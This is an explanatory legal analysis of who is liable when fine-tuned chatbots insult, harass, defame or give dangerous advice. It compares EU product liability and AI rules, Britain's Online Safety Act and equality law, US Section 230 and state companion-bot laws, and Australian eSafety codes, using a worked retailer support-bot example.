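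Under the revised Product Liability Directive, software now clearly counts as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial chatbot can still be liable for the chatbot.

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should apply the AI Act's concept of substantial modification here, so that every new AI provider is also a new manufacturer. If courts combined this with the Commission's one-third rule, tuning a model would almost never count as a substantial modification. But the Directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product or presents it as its own. A business that builds a chatbot around a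 tuned model and puts its name on it therefore probably qualifies as a manufacturer, regardless of how much the tuning changed the model.

A company that only modifies a product is not liable for defects in parts it didn't change. This is hard to apply to a language model, because tuning can alter its behaviour across many subjects. Hacker and Holweg suggest comparing the original and tuned models. If only the tuned model gives the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, the company that tuned it is responsible. If both do, the original developer may be liable too. This gives a company another reason to keep an unaltered copy of the model and the results of its tests.

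The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, even if the data also have a private use. Personal injury includes medically recognisable harm to mental health. Insult and discrimination do not qualify by themselves, however serious. Someone who developed clinical depression after months of abuse from a companion app might have a claim, but brief humiliation would not be enough.

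Even when bad advice leads to physical injury, the courts have yet to settle whether it makes a chatbot defective. The Directive treats software, but not information, as a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot operator could argue that the chatbot's replies are also only information. An injured user could answer that software is itself unsafe if it produces dangerous advice, which seems a stronger argument against a chatbot than against a newspaper.

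People harmed by discrimination or defamation must rely mainly on other laws, which vary between EU countries. According to Hacker and Holweg, liability for discrimination doesn't depend on fault, so a company that tuned a model carefully could still be liable if the model was biased. They also cite a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act once it knew that one of its automatic search suggestions violated someone's rights. A business that ignores complaints about its chatbot could face a similar argument.

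### A retailer tunes a support bot

Suppose a clothing retailer with 300 staff downloads an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model. It tunes the model on 40,000 old support tickets of about 250 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens. In January 2027 it puts the tuned model on its website as a chatbot under the retailer's name. The site also lets customers post reviews.

The tuning uses 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the retailer does not become a model provider under the Commission's test. It is still both the provider and the deployer of the bot. It must tell customers at the start of each chat that they are talking to AI, and probably remind them when the bot handles complaints. It must also mark generated text and train the staff who run the bot. The bot is new, so the extra time for older systems doesn't apply.

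In March the bot calls a customer an idiot for writing poor English and refuses her a refund. The insult doesn't breach the AI Act if the retailer gave the required notice. She has no right to report it under the DSA, because the bot's reply is not user content. She has no product liability claim, because she has suffered no injury or damage that the Directive covers. Consumer law may entitle her to the refund. If tests showed that the bot refused refunds more often to people from certain ethnic groups, she might also have a discrimination claim.

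Another customer then uses a chatbot elsewhere to write a threat against a named shop assistant and posts it as a review, so the retailer is now hosting illegal content. The shop assistant can report the review, and the retailer must deal with the report promptly. It is less clear whether the retailer also needs the complaints system that platforms must run. The DSA doesn't treat a service as a platform if hosting public content is only a minor feature of another service, and reviews on a shop's own website may fit that description.

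In June the bot tells a customer to clean a mouldy jacket with a mixture of two household products. The mixture gives off a toxic gas that damages his lungs. The Product Liability Directive covers this kind of injury, and the retailer probably counts as the bot's manufacturer. The retailer sends the same question 500 times to the original model and the tuned one. If the original warns against the mixture every time and the tuned model recommends it 30 times, the tuning probably caused the bad advice. The retailer could still argue that the advice was only information, but that defence is untested.

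The following year, the personnel department starts using the same model to rank job applicants. The high-risk rules have applied since December 2027, so the retailer must meet them before the first ranking, including the checks for bias in its data. Those checks will be difficult because the model was tuned on support tickets and the retailer has no evidence of how it ranks applicants. If the department had started before that date, the rules would not have applied yet, but a rejected applicant could still have sued for discrimination.

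## What do British, American and Australian law require?

No general law in Britain, the United States or Australia requires a support chatbot to be polite. British and Australian regulators can act against some services that produce illegal or sexual material, and several American states regulate companion apps. In all three countries, an employer may be liable for harassment or discrimination at work. Courts have rarely had to decide who is responsible for text that a company's own model generated, which leaves much of the law on liability to be inferred from older cases.

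### Which chatbots Britain's Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that a chatbot is covered if it, or the service it belongs to, lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or publishes pornographic images, video or audio.

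Most tuned support bots talk to one customer at a time and do none of these, so they fall outside the Act. A bot that searches several outside websites for its answers could count as a search service, even if a shop built it to deal with deliveries. The Act also exempts internal business tools, which would usually include a staff assistant, and services whose users can only comment on or review what the provider publishes. A retailer's customer reviews therefore raise fewer legal questions in Britain than under EU law.

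Letting users share their chatbots can bring a service within the UK Online Safety Act. Inside Global Tech's *Ofcom explains how the UK Online Safety Act will apply to* (2025) describes an open letter Ofcom sent to online services in November 2024. In it, Ofcom treats a site where people build chatbots for other users as a user-to-user service, and the chatbots' text as user-generated content. A company that tunes an open model to play characters and lets its customers publish new ones therefore has to deal with illegal text the characters produce.

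The content that these services must tackle includes criminal harassment, stalking and threats to kill. Many such offences depend on what the author intended or knew, which is a problem when the author is a program. For text from a bot, the Act requires the service to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. This works well for someone like Yannic Kilcher, who used GPT-4chan to post on a message board, but less well for a company whose support bot threatens a customer when nobody wanted or expected it to.

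Ofcom has opened an investigation into at least one companion app under pornography rules. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* reports that the regulator is examining whether Novi Ltd used adequate age checks. Novi's service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025.

### The planned extension to other chatbots

The British government intends to bring more chatbots under the Act, but the new duties do not apply yet. On 8 December 2026 it opened a consultation on how to do this, rather than whether to, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation ends on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The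 department gives Grok as an example of the gap in the law. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had made, but could not investigate the separate Grok service in the same way.

An April 2026 law created the power to make these regulations by adding section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The power covers "AI services". Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that these are internet services that can produce AI-generated content, even if only part of the service does so. That definition is wide enough to include a retailer's support bot, but the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says that the regulations may exempt some types of service or set thresholds. The regulations can also apply to foreign services that people in the UK can use, if there are reasonable grounds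 to believe that illegal AI-generated content poses a material risk of significant harm to those people.

A company covered by the new rules would have to assess and reduce the risk of its model producing illegal content. The maximum fine would be £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that the power covers only illegal conduct. The rules would therefore not apply to a bot that calls a customer stupid, but they might apply to one that writes threats on request.

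Children may get wider protection under a second April 2026 law, which lets ministers restrict their access to particular services or features. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also reports plans to ban sexual chatbot conversations with minors and require breaks for under-18s. The existing Act is still being introduced in stages. In the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027.

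### Who answers for the model's words in Britain

People harmed by a chatbot's words must rely mainly on laws that predate chatbots. A company that publishes a false statement can be liable for defamation if the statement causes serious harm to someone's reputation. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers a course of conduct by a person who knows, or ought to know, that it amounts to harassment. Someone who sends a series of model-written threats easily fits that description, but the company that supplied the model fits it much less well unless it knew what was happening and continued to help.

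Equality law may offer a more direct claim. A business that serves the public must not harass customers in ways related to characteristics such as race, sex or disability, although for services this protection does not cover religion or sexual orientation. If a support bot repeatedly mocked a customer's ethnic origin, the customer could argue that the business had harassed her through the bot. There appears to be no reported ruling on such a claim.

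Product liability is also uncertain. The EU's revised directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity without specifying whether software supplied over the internet counts. A person injured by a chatbot's advice would probably also argue negligence, which requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care.

### Harassment of staff in Britain

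Section 40 of the *Equality Act 2010* prohibits employers from harassing their employees or job applicants. Harassment means unwanted conduct that relates to a protected characteristic and violates someone's dignity or creates a hostile, degrading or offensive environment for them. Conduct can count as harassment because of its effect, even if nobody meant to offend.

The law is easiest to apply when a person approves the text. Wrigleys' *Will employers be liable for harassment by an AI tool* (2025) explains that if a manager asks a model for a letter to a disabled employee and sends a demeaning draft, the manager has committed the harassment and the model was only a tool. The employer is then liable unless it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent such conduct.

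Since 30 October 2026, employers can also be liable when outsiders harass their staff, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The new rule is in *Part 1 Employment rights* of the Employment Rights Act 2025. *Third party harassment*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, lists customers, contractors and members of the public as possible third parties and says the harassment can happen online. It suggests assessing the risks, recording incidents and warning customers about the consequences.

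Suppose a customer uses a company's chatbot to write racist messages and sends them to a support worker through the company's contact form. The customer is a third party, and a tribunal could ask why the company had no filter, ignored earlier complaints or left the customer's account open.

It is harder to say which law applies when a model abuses an employee without anyone directing it to. The law defines a third party as a person other than the employer and its employees, and a model is not a legal person. Wrigleys, writing before the change took effect, thought an employer was unlikely to be liable under the Equality Act here and that health and safety law might fit better. That law requires employers to protect workers' health as far as is reasonably practicable, whether the danger comes from a person or a machine.

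But section 40 also applies directly to the employer. If managers knew that an AI personnel assistant kept insulting disabled staff, an employee could argue that leaving it running was the employer's own conduct. The argument seems stronger if someone had already complained. No reported British ruling appears to have settled the point. Wrigleys also doubts that the tool's supplier would be liable for harassment, because supplying the tool is not the unwanted conduct.

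Employers have an additional duty to take steps to prevent sexual harassment before anyone complains, and the standard rose to "all reasonable steps" in October 2026. If an employee wins a related claim, a breach of this duty can increase the compensation by up to 25 per cent, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Harassment under the Employment Rights Act 2025*. An employer would therefore do well to test a companion-style assistant for sexual advances before giving it to staff.

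### Does Section 230 protect a company's own model?

In the United States, the main question for a company that publishes other people's words is usually whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects it. Under this 1996 law, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A social network can therefore carry a defamatory post without being liable as its publisher. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

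Supporters of legal protection for chatbots argue that a model's patterns come from text other people wrote, and that it replies only when a user asks for something. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other people's pages, and some have protected tools that treat lawful and unlawful material alike. A user who pastes in a defamatory paragraph and asks for better grammar has supplied nearly everything that makes the result defamatory. Supporters also worry that without protection, companies would withdraw useful services to avoid lawsuits over individual sentences.

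However, a chatbot writes sentences that may not appear anywhere in its training data. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a site loses Section 230 protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Court did not decide the question.

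The case against protection seems stronger, especially when the model produces an unprompted insult or makes up a criminal allegation. Fine-tuning strengthens that case further, because a company that chose the training examples and wrote the desired replies has done more to develop the output than one that only hosts users' posts. The appeals courts do not appear to have settled the matter.

Losing Section 230 protection would not automatically make a company liable, because the claimant would still have to prove a legal wrong. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It noted the company's warnings about errors, found no evidence of negligence and pointed out that the journalist had not believed the claim. A company that had tuned its model on gossip and removed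 the warnings would have had a weaker defence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on harm from a chatbot came before trial. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, relying mainly on the constitutional protection of free speech rather than Section 230.

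In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, rather than claims about ideas in the conversations. This distinction matters to a company that tunes a model to keep users talking, because a claimant could call the tuning a design choice.

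Google remained in the case partly because Garcia alleged that it played a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. A developer that only publishes weights, and never deals with the company that tunes them, would have a better argument that it did not.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury considered whether the chatbot caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

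### What American services have to remove or disclose

American law imposes no general duty to filter abusive text, and the Constitution would limit any attempt to create one. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, a narrow exception, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic fakes, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

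The removal duty mainly affects public services that provide a forum for users' content. It would not normally apply to a stand-alone text chatbot or require a platform to remove a cruel message that has no image. If a company's app lets users publish pictures, the duty applies whether they are photographs or model-generated images.

States have gone further with companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who makes such a chatbot available to users in the state. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for customer service or a business's internal operations.

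The operator has to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It also needs a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must give reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

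New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025. It requires companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Maine's disclosure law covers ordinary sales and support bots that might mislead a consumer into thinking they are human. None of these laws depends on how much tuning the company did. A support bot covered by Maine's rule could fall under California's instead if the business gave it a memory and an affectionate character.

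The Trump administration has tried to curb state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also asked advisers to draft federal legislation that would override many of them, but not those on child safety. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so companies have to comply with them unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

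### What American employers owe their staff

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate laws cover age and disability. Harassment breaks these laws when it is so severe or pervasive that the employee finds the work environment hostile and a reasonable person would too.

An employee can't experience a demeaning summary as a hostile environment if only her manager sees it. She might still have a discrimination claim if she lost a promotion because of the summary.

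If a model insults employees directly, courts would have to decide what it most resembles, such as a supervisor, a co-worker or a customer. Employers are often automatically liable for harassment by supervisors, though they have a defence in some cases. They are usually liable for harassment by co-workers if they knew or should have known about it and failed to act. Many courts have applied the same test to harassment by customers, but in 2025 the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee rejected it in *Bivens v. Zep*. In those states, an employer is liable for a customer's harassment only if it intended the harassment.

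A company could argue that its model, like a customer, is not an employee. A harassed employee could reply that the company chose the model, controls it and can switch it off within minutes. The employee's argument seems stronger, particularly after a complaint, but no reported American ruling appears to decide whether an employer is liable for a tool that harasses staff by itself.

Claims of biased selection have a clearer legal basis. An employer that did not intend to discriminate can still be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group if it cannot justify the practice. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still bring them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal court has allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a software supplier acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools.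 An outside firm that tunes a hiring model and runs it for clients could face the same kind of claim.

States are adding their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion if it has a discriminatory effect. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep records from automated decision systems for four years. They also make the quality or absence of an employer's bias testing relevant evidence.

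### Australia's codes for models and companion apps

Australia has the most specific rules of the three countries for altered models, although they concern extreme and age-restricted material rather than ordinary rudeness. eSafety, the national online safety regulator, wrote a standard that took effect in December 2024 and applies to most websites and apps. It covers material including child sexual exploitation, terrorist propaganda and extreme violence, in text as well as images.

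The standard has a separate category for high-impact generative AI services, which let users generate material with a model and carry a more than immaterial risk of producing the most serious kinds. These services must build in safeguards, test for the risk and handle complaints. A fine-tuned support bot with effective refusals and filters would probably not be in this category, but it could be if the company removed the refusals and offered the bot to the public without strong filters.

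Sites that distribute models form another category. In 2025 eSafety raised concerns with Hugging Face after people misused downloaded models to create child abuse material. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risk that models they upload will be misused in this way. A company that publishes its tuned weights there must now consider what others could make with them. Breaches of the standard can lead to penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

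Further codes covering companion chatbots took effect in March 2026. Chatbots that could expose children to sexual conversations or to encouragement of self-harm need safeguards, which may include age checks. In October 2025, eSafety demanded explanations from four companion-chatbot companies, including Chai Research, whose earlier app ran on a tuned version of GPT-J. The codes apply to what the companion does, so an operator can't avoid them by showing that the behaviour came from the original model.

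Under another part of Australian law, eSafety can order a service to remove material that is menacing, harassing or offensive if an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that it was probably intended to cause serious harm to a particular adult. If someone writes a threat with a chatbot and then posts it, the intention to consider is naturally the sender's. Intention is harder to judge when an automated account posts the material, because the account's owner may never have read it.

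### Australian liability and workplace duties

An Australian company may find it hard to argue that it did not publish what its chatbot wrote. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), the High Court held that news organisations had published readers' comments on their Facebook pages, even though they did not know about those comments. In *Google v Defteros* (2022), it held that Google had not published an article merely by linking to it. A company whose own model generates the text seems closer to the news organisations than to Google, but neither case concerned AI.

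The Australian Consumer Law expressly includes computer software in its definition of goods. That gives people injured by a tuned model a clearer basis for a claim than they have in Britain, though a court might treat an online chatbot as a service. The law also prohibits misleading conduct by businesses, even if it is unintentional. A shop could therefore face a claim if its bot wrongly denies a customer's right to a refund.

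Since December 2022, Australian employers have had a positive duty to take reasonable and proportionate measures against sexual harassment and workplaces that are hostile on the ground of sex. The Fair Work Act separately prohibits sexual harassment connected with work, including by people outside the organisation. Its bullying provisions refer to repeated unreasonable behaviour by an individual or group of individuals, and a model is not an individual.

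Australian work health and safety law requires businesses to manage psychological as well as physical hazards. An employee harmed by an abusive staff tool would need to show only that the employer had failed to manage a risk, not that the tool was a person. No reported Australian decision appears to have applied this duty to a chatbot that harassed staff.

### When the tuning itself matters

Fine-tuning is rarely unlawful in itself. The clearest exception is section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to "make or adapt" something for use in creating child sexual abuse images. Once the section takes effect, prosecutors will not need to show that the altered model ever produced an image. People who possess or supply such a model, but not the person who adapts it, have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was.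 Managers who consent to the offence can also be personally liable.

Section 72 was not yet in force in August 2026. It covers images, so it would not apply to a model that only writes abusive text. But it also covers "facilitating the creation" of images, so it might apply to a text model tuned to write instructions for an image generator. Osborne Clarke describes a parallel offence for tools made or adapted to produce fake intimate images.

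Since January 2026, Texas law has prohibited developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. Accidentally removing a model's refusals during fine-tuning would not break this law, but deliberately training a character to urge users to hurt themselves might.

In negligence cases, courts consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable care. The risk that tuning weakens refusals is now well known, so a company that tests nothing will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the result. Test records can help a company's case if they show that it looked for abuse and repaired the model, but they can harm its case if they show that it found the abuse and released the model anyway.

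Control also affects how far a company can blame the original developer. A business that holds the weights, writes the standing instructions and reads the logs can stop a harmful pattern that the developer can't see. Even if the behaviour began with the original model, a company that learns of the abuse and leaves the bot online has made its own decision to keep it running.

Liability under discrimination law often doesn't depend on how a model was made. If a hiring tool unjustifiably disadvantages older applicants, careful tuning is not a defence to a claim based on the tool's effects. Similarly, a British platform has to deal with an illegal threat whether a model or a person wrote it.

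A company that downloads a model with its refusals already removed falls between these cases. It chose a product without the safeguard, often one with "uncensored" in the name, but did not remove the safeguard itself. A court could see little difference between choosing such a model and removing the safeguard. It could also find the choice reasonable if only trained moderators used the model and the company kept filters and logs around it. No reported case in the three countries appears to have tested this.
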